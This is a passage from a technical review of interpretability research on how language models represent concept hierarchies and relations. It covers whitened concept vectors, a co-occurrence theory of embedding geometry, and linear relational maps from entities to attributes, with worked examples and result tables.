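In the blegg example, the dot product has the right size because token a is on both lists. Choe and colleagues showed by calculation that random vectors give the same result whenever the child's words are a subset of the parent's. The cosine then varies around zero by about 0.022, matching the critics' estimate. Their conclusion therefore holds for nested lists, but it depends on the nesting as well as the dimension.

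Replacing the parent with a randomly chosen concept is a weak control because it removes the overlap between the word lists as well as the relation in meaning. Suppose every word in a vocabulary is a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, so that no two words are more alike than any other two. The table gives the expected cosine between a parent and child − parent in this vocabulary when each concept vector is the mean of its word vectors. These illustrative values do not come from a real model.

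| Words used for each mean | Child's size relative to parent | Child's own parent | Unrelated concept as parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | One half | 0 | −0.58 |
| All | One tenth | 0 | −0.30 |
| Separate random 70% samples | One half | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| Separate random 70% samples | One tenth | −0.10 | −0.30 |

To see where the last row comes from, suppose the parent has N words and the child has N/10. The parent's mean uses 0.7N words, so its squared length is 1/(0.7N), or 1.43/N. The child's squared length is ten times as large. On average, 49% of the child's words are in both samples, so the dot product of the two means is 1/N. The dot product of the parent with child − parent is therefore 1/N − 1.43/N = −0.43/N, and dividing by the lengths of these two vectors gives −0.10. With an unrelated parent, the dot product of the two means is zero, so the dot product of the parent with child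 − parent is −1.43/N, and dividing by the lengths gives −0.30.

The words in this vocabulary have no meaning, yet a researcher who saw −0.10 for real parents and −0.30 for random ones might conclude that the vectors encode the hierarchy.

### A fair control

A fair control uses invented hierarchies with the same nesting as the real ones. Every list keeps its size and its overlaps with other lists, and only the words change. Shuffling the output vectors among the tokens does this. In Park's example, a child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Park admits that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and says that the second version of the paper added this control in response.

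The real and invented hierarchies differed only when each concept used a separate random sample of 70% of its words. The cosines then differed by about 0.2, which Park takes as evidence that the right angles don't result merely from nesting or high dimension.

The gap shows that something about the real words matters, but it may not be the hierarchy. Suppose a parent has 100 words and its child has 50 of them. With separate 70% samples and no resemblance between words, the expected cosine is −0.24, as in the table. Now suppose all 100 words share one component that makes up a tenth of each word's squared length, and are otherwise perpendicular. The expected cosine rises to −0.08, most of the way to zero, even though the child is an arbitrary half of the parent and its words share nothing that the parent's other words lack. A gap like the one Choe and colleagues found could therefore arise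 because animal words resemble one another, without the model representing mammals as a group.

A stricter control would keep "animal" and replace "mammal" with an equally large random set of animal words. If the cosine stayed as close to zero, the right angle would not be evidence of anything specific to mammals.

Two of Choe and colleagues' results hold up better. One is the test on words left out of the fitting, which invented categories fail. If we estimate "blegg" from a and b alone, its vector is (a + b)/2, which has a dot product of zero with c and so doesn't identify c as a blegg. Real animal words pass because the words left out share something with the words in the sample.

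The other result is that sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors, and shuffling destroyed this similarity. This shows that whitened vectors can keep a good deal of information about which concepts are related, so the critics go too far when they write on their conference poster that whitening makes "almost everything almost orthogonal". The two results support the claim that related words share directions and that related concepts have similar vectors, but neither requires a right angle between parent and child − parent.

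### Testing the whitened coordinates across languages

Golechha and colleagues also question the definitions behind the whitening. Park and colleagues identify a concept with a set of word pairs, but a pair can express more than one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in sex and are also different playing cards. It is unclear which pairs of single tokens would define concepts such as truthfulness or sycophancy.

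Even if the definitions are sound, whitening might help only by weakening a few directions in which output vectors vary a lot, without finding meaningful coordinates. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested this by using a concept vector from one language, such as "male to female", to predict the corresponding vector in another. The usual method finds the rotation that best aligns the two languages' vectors. Acharya and colleagues whitened each language's vectors before finding the rotation, then undid the whitening in the target language. They scored the predicted vector by its cosine with the one they had found directly in that language.

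As a control, Acharya and colleagues used fake whitening that stretched and shrank the space by the same amounts as real whitening, but along random directions. If the real directions carry meaning, real whitening should do better than the fake version. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and fake whitening beat it 51.0% of the time. Both barely improved on the rotation, with average cosine gains of 0.0009 and 0.0010, and the difference between the two methods was far from significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping the strongest directions.

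The result is evidence against using the causal inner product to match languages, but it is weak evidence about hierarchies. The test used 27 contrasts between word pairs, such as male and female or country and capital, and did not measure angles between parent and child concepts.

Acharya and colleagues may also not have tested the causal inner product quite as Park and colleagues define it. Whitening the output vectors leaves the model's scores unchanged only if the hidden states get the inverse transformation. Acharya and colleagues apply the output-vector transformation to their concept vectors, which their methods section describes as differences between hidden states. But an appendix says the concept vectors come from the output matrix, in which case the transformation would be correct.

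Another of their findings fits Park and colleagues' theory better. In most of the 17 models, differences between hidden states had more weight than random vectors along directions in which output vectors vary little, though OLMoE-1B-7B was a clear exception. Differences between output vectors showed the opposite tendency in the four models they checked. The theory predicts a shift of this kind because it converts the direction for reading a concept into the direction for changing it by dividing by the variance of the output vectors along each axis, which moves weight towards the axes with little variance. The agreement is only qualitative, since the hidden states came from single words without context.

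Acharya and colleagues also split each concept vector into a part along high-variance directions and a part along low-variance directions, then added each part to hidden states separately. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-variance part harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text more. At one strength, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not.

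## Predicting the hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Shuffling Gemma's output vectors destroys the similarity between sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird", so the similarity must come from something the model learned from text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart argue that it comes from how often words appear near each other. They work out which axes should separate the words of a hierarchy and which should matter most. Their theory applies to word2vec, and they also test its predictions on Gemma-2B.

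### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts with a table M that has a row and a column for every word. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that two nearby words are i and j. If words ignored each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). Each entry of the table measures the departure from this:

M(i, j) = 2 × [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never appear together. It cannot exceed 2. For pairs close to chance, it nearly equals their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)).

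Word2vec learns something similar to this table without computing it. It is trained to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs, using the dot product of two vectors as the score. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that the best score for each pair is its pointwise mutual information minus a constant. Their proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every pair to reach its best score independently. Real word vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so training can only approximate these scores, and the proof doesn't establish which approximation it reaches.

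*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves for the word vectors that a close relative of word2vec learns. It replaces the training objective with a polynomial approximation and reduces the weight of frequent word pairs. Training then makes the dot products of the word vectors match M as closely as possible in squared error, and the eigenvectors of M give the solution. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by M. The factor by which M scales it is its eigenvalue.

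A model with 300 dimensions keeps the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and each becomes an axis. A word's coordinate on an axis is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. Axes with larger eigenvalues appear earlier in training. The proof depends on a special choice of weights, but the resulting vectors closely resembled word2vec's when the researchers trained both models on Wikipedia.

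### Co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet

Nava and Wyart assume that M(i, j) depends only on the distance between the two words in WordNet, the number of is-a links on the path between them. Their example is a seven-word tree in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish".

To check the assumption, they took the English Wikipedia of November 2023, kept only the words that WordNet lists as nouns, and counted word pairs up to 16 positions apart, giving closer pairs more weight. The average entry of M fell roughly exponentially with distance d, and they fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d). The last column below converts the curve's values into co-occurrence rates relative to chance.

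| Distance | Example | f(d) | Relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flower, flower | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | flower, plant | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | flower, tree | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | flower, animal | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | flower, bird | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

Most of the effect is therefore between a word and its immediate relatives. Co-occurrence still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth, so the decline is not solely due to closer pairs tending to share a more specific common ancestor. These results are averages, and the theory ignores how individual pairs vary around them.

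### Why the eigenvectors follow the tree

Swapping "bird" and "fish" changes no distance in the tree, because both are one link from "animal", two from "organism" and four from "flower". Swapping "animal" and "plant" also changes no distance, as long as "bird" and "fish" trade places with "flower" and "tree". If M depends only on distance, these swaps leave it unchanged.

This symmetry makes some eigenvectors easy to find. One is the list with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other five words. Multiplying it by M gives f(4) − f(4) = 0 for "flower", and the contributions from "bird" and "fish" cancel in the same way for "organism", "plant", "animal" and "tree". The result is f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 for "bird" and −1.80 for "fish". This is 1.80 times the original list, so the eigenvalue is 1.80.

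The first theorem extends this to any tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children and all branches are equally deep. The eigenvectors can be chosen so that each is one of two kinds. Some give the same number to all words at the same level. The others contrast the two sides of a single branching point and are zero outside it. For the seven words and the fitted curve, the four largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors are:

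| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The first axis has the same sign throughout and separates only the levels of the hierarchy. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

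The second theorem explains this order. In the idealised tree, every entry of M is positive, and when a symmetric matrix has only positive entries, the entries of its top eigenvector all have the same sign. The first eigenvector therefore cannot contrast one branch with another, because that would require both positive and negative entries.

Among the contrasts, the coarser one comes first. The contrast between birds and fish involves a single level, so one number, 1.80, describes it. The contrast between plants and animals involves two levels, so it takes a matrix with two rows and two columns:

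| | plant against animal | flower and tree against bird and fish |
|---|---|---|
| **plant against animal** | 1.80 | 0.74 |
| **flower and tree against bird and fish** | 0.74 | 2.11 |

The top-left entry is again f(0) − f(2), because "plant" and "animal" are siblings just as "bird" and "fish" are. Adding a row and a column to a symmetric matrix never lowers its largest eigenvalue, so the larger matrix's largest eigenvalue must be at least 1.80, and it is 2.71. The same argument works at every depth, so the leading eigenvalue of a split higher in the tree is always at least as large as that of a split further down.

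This ordering of the splits requires only that co-occurrence depend on distance, not that it decrease with distance. The decrease does guarantee that "plant" is on the same side as "flower" and "tree". The ordering applies only to the leading eigenvector of each split. A second contrast between the plant and animal branches, with "plant" on the side of "bird" and "fish", has an eigenvalue of 1.20, lower than those of both finer splits. The remaining two eigenvalues, 1.73 and 1.06, belong to axes that separate only levels.

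Together with the result on training, this implies that a word2vec-like model should learn to separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. Its vectors should also keep the coarse distinctions when they have too few dimensions for the fine ones.

### Testing the prediction on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart could not compare eigenvectors one by one because the splits at "plant" and "animal" have the same eigenvalue. Any mixture of their eigenvectors is therefore also an eigenvector, such as one that separates "flower" and "bird" from "tree" and "fish". In real data, small irregularities determine which mixture appears.

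They therefore compared the spaces that the top k eigenvectors span. Their alignment measure is the sum of the squared dot products between each of the k predicted eigenvectors and each of the k measured ones, divided by k. It is 1 if the two spaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two planes that share one axis and whose other axes are perpendicular score 0.5. For 15 words, a random space would score k/15 on average, so all scores rise to 1 as k approaches 15.

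The tests used nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Nava and Wyart chose one word for each WordNet meaning and removed unclear cases, which left 11,735 words. They sampled 15-word trees with three levels of branching below the root, taking up to 5,000 trees for each root. Only 21 words had enough descendants to serve as roots. Relying on the result about training, they computed word2vec's vectors from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of the Wikipedia table instead of training the model.

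For both these vectors and Gemma's output vectors, the alignment was well above its level after the researchers shuffled vectors among all the words. They could also test smaller, seven-word trees with 144 different roots, and for most of these roots the alignment also exceeded a stricter control. The results for Gemma were similar without whitening, so they depend less on the choice of coordinates than Choe and colleagues' right angles, which disappeared without whitening.

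The stricter control shuffles the 15 vectors only within their own tree, and the larger trees also outperform it. This partly answers the objection that animal words may merely resemble one another, without the model representing the groups among them. Shuffling preserves any component that all 15 words share, so such a component cannot explain the difference.

The control also doesn't establish that the vectors distinguish plants from animals. The shuffle mixes general words with specific ones, so vectors that differed only by level would still match the predicted first axis better than shuffled ones. Shuffling words only within each level would isolate the effect of the branches.

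### Right angles without a language model

Choe and colleagues predicted that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference child − parent. They derived this from how a concept vector should act when added to a hidden state. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angle in vectors that involve no hidden states. They assigned each pair of WordNet words the dot product f(d), constructed vectors with those dot products, and estimated each concept's vector from a random 70% of its words, drawn separately for each concept, as Choe and colleagues had done. The cosines between the parent and difference vectors clustered near zero, though with more spread than in Gemma. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the cosines moved away from zero.

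The seven-word tree shows where the right angle comes from. Suppose each concept vector is the mean of its words' vectors, so that "animal" is the mean for "animal", "bird" and "fish". The concept vectors for plant and animal are equally long because swapping the branches changes nothing. The midpoint of two equally long vectors is perpendicular to the line that joins them. The concept vector for organism points in nearly the same direction as this midpoint, and differs only because its mean also includes the word "organism". The cosine between the organism vector and animal − organism is −0.02.

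This cosine comes from complete, nested lists, which give a right angle even for unrelated words, so the test with separate samples is more informative.

The vectors in this experiment came from distances in WordNet and two numbers fitted to Wikipedia, not from co-occurrence counts for individual pairs of words, so "from co-occurrence alone" overstates the result. The experiment shows that nearly right angles appear whenever similarity falls with distance in the tree in this way, but it cannot show why similarity falls in Gemma.

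### The same approach to analogies, circles and maps

Wyart, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues had already explained word analogies in a similar way in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or royal, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. Suppose words of the same sex appear together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, and words of opposite sex half as often. Replacing "queen" with "king" then raises the logarithm of co-occurrence with every male word by log 3 and lowers it by log 3 with every female word. Replacing "woman" with "man" has the same effect, so king − queen = man − woman. An earlier proof, in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), assumed that the vectors reproduce the whole co-occurrence table. In the 2025 model, the analogies hold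 with only about as many dimensions as there are attributes. The model also explains why analogies survive when researchers delete all direct co-occurrences of pairs such as king and queen. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and only 128 of their 32,640 pairs differ in sex alone, so the rest of the table still determines the direction for sex. On Wikipedia, deleting such pairs reduced accuracy on analogy questions only slightly.

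A different symmetry explains the geometry of months and years, which vary in a cycle or continuously. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the co-occurrence table nearly unchanged, and its eigenvectors are waves around the calendar. The two slowest waves, a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle a year, place the months on a circle. Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve, while US states form a distorted map. These shapes appeared in word vectors from Wikipedia and inside language models. The circle of months remained when the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also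 depend on the season, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months.

Nava and Wyart's theory explains hierarchies, which both papers left unexplained. In all three cases, a regularity in how words co-occur determines the main axes of the vectors. But the tests that removed co-occurrences and checked whether the geometry survived provide evidence that the hierarchy paper lacks. No one has yet run such a test for a hierarchy, or retrained a language model on text with altered is-a statistics.

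### Does the model need a mechanism for hierarchy?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". This is reasonable, because if vectors computed from word counts have the same main axes as Gemma's output vectors, finding those axes in Gemma is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for is-a relations. Their stronger claim, that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it", goes further than the evidence. They compared Gemma and the word counts separately with the same idealised tree, and two sets of vectors can match a tree for different reasons.

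Something other than co-occurrence can also produce such geometry. *Beyond Co-occurence* describes a controlled setting in which each input has a different next token. The representations still grouped inputs by shared attributes early in training. If something similar happens in Gemma, co-occurrence would explain only part of the result.

The model may still use the geometry even if it has a statistical origin. Moving the final hidden state along an axis that separates plant words from animal words changes their relative odds, whatever created the axis. It is an open question whether earlier layers move the state along this axis when the text is about a plant. In their paper on months, Karkada and colleagues, who include Nava and Wyart, write that representations matter because models exploit their geometry. Their example is that models use circular structure to add months, as in "five months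 after November". Only interventions can settle whether something similar happens with is-a relations.

The theory also doesn't describe how a transformer learns its output vectors. Each training step moves the correct token's output vector towards the hidden state and the others away from it. The hidden state depends on the whole preceding text, not just on which words appear nearby.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked these vectors during the training of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They trained probes to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, and tested them on held-out words. The categories became readable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, while the output vectors were reorganising. This early timing fits the co-occurrence account, since other studies have found that language models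 learn simple word correlations before more complex ones. But the probes covered only broad categories, so they don't show whether coarse splits appear before fine ones, as the theory would predict.

The agreement is weakest in the middle of the model. When Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B single words such as "Animal" and took the hidden states from the middle layer, the alignment was still stronger than in the shuffled controls but much weaker than for the output vectors. Single words are an unusual input for a language model, which normally receives whole sentences.

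Nava and Wyart's theory leaves out ambiguous words, for which context matters most. "May" is a month and also a common verb, so Karkada and colleagues excluded it when they recovered the circle of months from word counts. They found that in a language model, the circle improves from layer to layer if the text makes clear that "May" is a month. A theory that gives each word a single fixed vector cannot explain this change.

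## Fitting a linear map from an entity to its attribute

Most entity names have more than one token, so researchers who study facts about entities work with hidden states instead of output vectors. Hernandez and colleagues test whether a single affine map per relation can take the subject's hidden state at an early or middle layer to the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer.

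### How to fit the map

Let s be the subject's state and f(s) the final state the model computes from it at the end of the prompt. The function f runs through many layers and is not linear, but like any smooth function, it is nearly linear close to any one subject. Its slope there is a matrix called the Jacobian, J. Each entry of J measures how much one number in the final state changes when one number in the subject's state changes slightly.

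The method has six steps:

1. Choose a relation, a prompt such as "The capital city of France is", and a layer.
2. Pick eight reference subjects. Before each one's prompt, put the other seven facts as examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with a capital.
3. For each reference subject, record its state sᵢ, the final state f(sᵢ) and the Jacobian Jᵢ.
4. Average over the eight subjects.
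5. For a new subject with state s, compute LRE(s) = mean f(sᵢ) + β · mean Jᵢ(s − sᵢ), where β is a fixed number.
6. Take the dot product of the result with every output vector. The token with the highest score is the map's answer.

The formula in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the average final state of the reference subjects and adds a correction for how the new subject differs from them. Hernandez and colleagues write the map as βWs + b, where W is the average Jacobian and b is the average of f(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. The two versions are identical when β is 1 and otherwise differ by a fixed vector, because Hernandez and colleagues multiply only Ws by β.

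Eight subjects can be enough to fit the map's millions of numbers because each Jacobian supplies a full matrix of slopes, taken from the model's computation. Ordinary regression would need far more subjects.

### One fact, step by step

Suppose each state has two numbers and the output vectors are (1, 0) for Paris, (−1, 0) for Rome and (0, 1) for Tokyo. The reference subjects are France and Italy. France has the state (2, 0) and the final state (5, 0), which predicts Paris. Italy has the state (−2, 0) and the final state (−1, 0), which predicts Rome. France's Jacobian multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 0.25, while Italy's multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.75. The new subject is Japan, with the state (0, 2).

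The average final state is (2, 0). Japan differs from France by (−2, 2), which France's Jacobian maps to (−1, 0.5). Japan differs from Italy by (2, 2), which Italy's Jacobian maps to (1, 1.5). The average of these two results is (0, 1).

With β = 1, the map gives (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1) for Japan. Paris scores 2 and Tokyo scores 1, so the map wrongly gives Paris. It also gives Paris for Italy, because the average final state outweighs the correction. With β = 2.25, the value that Hernandez and colleagues chose for GPT-J, the result for Japan is (2, 2.25), and Tokyo has the highest score. The map now gives Rome for Italy and still gives Paris for France.

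The correction is too small because the slopes at the reference subjects are too shallow. Those slopes imply that going from France to Italy lowers the first number of the final state by 2, but it falls by 6. Hernandez and colleagues measured the same kind of shortfall in GPT-J, where the real change from one subject to another was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. The change between two points is the sum of the slopes along the way, so the model's function must be steeper between subjects than at them.

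They also point to layer normalisation, which rescales states to a standard size. The length of a change in the subject's state therefore isn't preserved in the output, so the Jacobian may get the direction of the resulting change right but its size wrong.

A single β for all relations is a crude correction, but it improves faithfulness. GPT-J's average faithfulness was 43% with β = 1, 59% with β = 2.25 and 52% with β = 5. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject but still agreed with the model 17% of the time, so a score of 20% on some relation is not impressive.

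### Results for 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-J in 2023, with further tests on GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. They collected about 11,000 facts covering 47 relations, of which 26 were factual, 8 concerned common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 were linguistic and 7 concerned biases (such as the gender associated with an occupation). They tested the map only on facts that the model got right, about half of them for GPT-J. On these facts, a map that agrees with the model also gives the true object, or at least its first token, which is all they checked.

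Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. The published scores average about 78% for linguistic relations, 64% for common sense, 48% for facts and just over 80% for bias. Several of the bias relations have only two possible answers, though, so guessing would be right half the time on those.

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model, for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The map's output matched the model's for 87.5% of countries' capitals and 7.5% of people's fathers. The table compares some of the results.

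| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | not tested |
| verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | not tested |
| country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| country to capital | 24 | 88% | 87.5% |
| object to broader class | 10 | 85% | not tested |
| athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 95% |
| person to instrument | 6 | 59% | 89% |
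| city to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 80% |
| company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 54% |
| person to mother | 962 | 14% | 7% |
| person to father | 968 | 7% | 7.5% |
| company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 5% |

The row for broader classes is an is-a relation, and it is among the better ones in GPT-J.

The higher scores in the last column don't necessarily mean that newer models are more linear, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they then scored, which favours the map. Hernandez and colleagues used a single β for every relation in GPT-J. The figure for capitals is coarse because it comes from fewer than ten test countries. The low scores are more convincing, since parents and CEOs stayed below 10% even with this favourable procedure.

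Scoring by the first token can also be badly misleading. In OLMo-3, the relations for US presidents' birth years and election years at first scored 100%. Its tokenizer separates the space before a number from the digits, so the map's prediction matched the model's only because both were a space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

Besides the constant offset, Hernandez and colleagues compared their map with three simpler methods: decoding the subject's state directly, fitting a linear regression to eight examples, and applying their method to the name's input vector, before any layer had processed it. All of these agreed with GPT-J less often than their map did. The regression was a weak baseline, for the reason given above. The input vector is a more useful comparison, because its poor result shows that the map depends on what the early layers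 add and not just on the name itself.

The wording of the prompt made little difference. Four prompts for a capital gave 84% to 87%, and three for an occupation gave 41% to 46%. The layer mattered more. For athletes and their sports, the map worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When Hernandez and colleagues removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the name, this drop disappeared. They suggest that late layers replace information about the current word with information needed to predict the next one, so information about the sport stays if the sport is the next word.

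For changes in the form of a word, the matrix may be enough without the added vector. Xia and Kalita (2025, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*) used Ws alone on relations adapted from the BATS analogy test and reached 90% faithfulness on morphological relations. They found similar results in several languages and models.

### Changing the answer through the inverse map

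To test whether the model uses what the map describes, Hernandez and colleagues run the map backwards, as in the landmark example. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To change this to "guitar", they take the final state o′ that the model computes for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and subtract the final state o for Miles Davis. They then change the subject's state by

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

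where W† is an approximate inverse of W. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the most probable next token.

An exact inverse of W would amplify noise. Suppose W doubles the first number and multiplies the second by 0.01, and the desired change in the output is (4, 0.1), where the 0.1 is noise. The exact inverse gives (2, 10), which is mostly noise. The approximate inverse drops the weak direction and gives (2, 0). In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues kept between 17 and 243 directions, depending on the relation.

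By the map's formula, Δs should also be divided by β. The paper omits this division because larger edits worked better, which also suggests that the map gets directions right more reliably than sizes.

Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, while faithfulness averaged 59%. For cities and their countries, the figures were 89% and 44%. Part of the gap arises because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions that gave the best edits. An edit is also less demanding because it uses only the difference between two final states, so an error in b doesn't affect it.

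They checked that the edit did more than write the answer into the subject's position. Inserting the output vector for "guitar" or the final state o′ there did not have the same effect. In the relations for which they plotted the comparison, replacing the state for Miles Davis with the actual state for Cat Stevens reproduced the edit's effect, so the edited state works much like that of a real subject with the new attribute. The model's text also stayed fluent. For example, after one edit, GPT-J attributed Siri to Google and added that it had been a great success within Google Maps.

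The forward map can recover a fact even when false statements in the prompt have made the model's output wrong. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had it complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J's top answer was the true object only 2% of the time. The map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true object first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

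### Where the map fails

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's answers for more than 6% of these companies. Changing the layer or the reference subjects didn't help. The researchers conclude that the model retrieves these names by a more complicated, non-linear process. The relations on which the linear methods did worst tend to have names of people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest that such large sets of answers may not fit into a linear code at a single layer.

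First-token scoring can't explain these failures, because it makes the task easier. The 968 fathers in the data have only 400 different first tokens, so a map could be marked correct for predicting a different man with the same first name.

Even when a linear map works well for a relation, it fails for some entities. Rohweder and colleagues collected 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Morocco. OLMo-3 named all 22 capitals correctly, but the map reproduced only 12. It gave Paris for both Morocco and Ivory Coast, and repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan. Errors were more common among countries that appear less often in text. Rohweder and colleagues attribute much of the variation between relations to what the subject's state already contains, regardless of the relation.

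These results don't rule out an affine map for CEOs. Each method used either eight examples or none, and a better estimate of the map might succeed.

### From a map to a direction

A map for "is located in the country of" covers all countries at once. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use its inverse to obtain a separate direction for each country. To find the direction for "located in France", they take the states that the model produces for the answer "France", subtract b, apply the approximate inverse and average the results:

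v = mean W†(o − b)

They then scale v to length 1. Because v lies in the same space as the subjects' states, it should have a large dot product with the state for Paris and a smaller one with the state for Berlin. The method connects two of the linear claims, because a map for a relation yields a direction for each of the relation's objects.

When fitting the map, Chanin and colleagues also took the object's state from layer 21 of Llama-2-7B, instead of the last of its 32 layers, and averaged it over all the object's tokens. Averaging can distinguish Bill Gates from the Bill of Rights, which the original method can't do because both begin with "Bill".

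They tested the directions on the relations collected by Hernandez and colleagues, leaving out one-to-one relations such as countries and capitals, where every test object would be new. To classify a subject, they chose the object whose direction had the largest dot product with the subject's state. To edit the state, they subtracted the direction for the current object and added the one for a new object, in every layer. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one. Hernandez and colleagues used a harder test, in which the new object had to become the top answer.

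One baseline was a linear support vector machine, a standard probe that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. Another was the average state of all training subjects with the same object.

| Method | Classification, Llama-2-7B | Edits, Llama-2-7B | Classification, GPT-J | Edits, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Inverse map, last layer and first token only | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
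| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average state | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The inverse map's advantage over the support vector machine in editing was statistically significant in both models, on all five random splits of the data. Its advantage in classification was significant only in Llama-2. In GPT-J, it classified significantly better on one split and significantly worse on another.

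The comparison may understate how well the average state works. Average states for France and Germany are probably similar, because all the subjects are cities in similar sentences. Chanin and colleagues scale each direction to length 1 before subtracting, so the difference between two similar directions is short and changes the model's state only slightly. If their cosine is 0.95, for example, the difference has a length of 0.32, compared with 1.41 for two perpendicular directions.

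The inverse performed best when it kept only about 200 of the matrix's 4,096 directions. Using subject states from earlier rather than later layers improved edits but worsened classification.

Chanin and colleagues were puzzled to find that, when they fitted the map on a single example, an object's direction worked much better if the example had a different object. Classification accuracy was 69% with a different object and 31% with the same one. For instance, the direction for France worked better if the example was a city in another country. The formula may explain why. With a single example, b equals the final state for that subject minus Ws₁. If the subject is Paris, o − b is roughly Ws₁, and applying the inverse gives back roughly the state for Paris, which is a direction for one city and doesn't contrast France with other countries. If the subject is Berlin, o − b also contains the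 difference between the final states for France and Germany, which the direction needs.

Chanin and colleagues also warn that a model can give the right answer without having stored the fact. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. In such cases, the subject's state may not contain the attribute for a linear method to find, which could explain some of the failures on parent relations.

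### Matching the whole distribution

Faithfulness counts only the top answer. Valer and colleagues test a stricter property that Marconato and colleagues defined, in which a linear function of the subject's state has to reproduce the model's probabilities as well. In place of names, they use whole sentences, and in place of a relation, a question such as which tense the sentence is in. The probe receives the hidden state for the sentence without the question. It has one weight vector w and one number b for each possible answer y, and computes

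q(y) = exp(w_y · s + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′ · s + b_y′)

The sum runs over the permitted answers, here "past", "present" and "future". Relational linearity holds exactly if q equals the model's probabilities p for every sentence.

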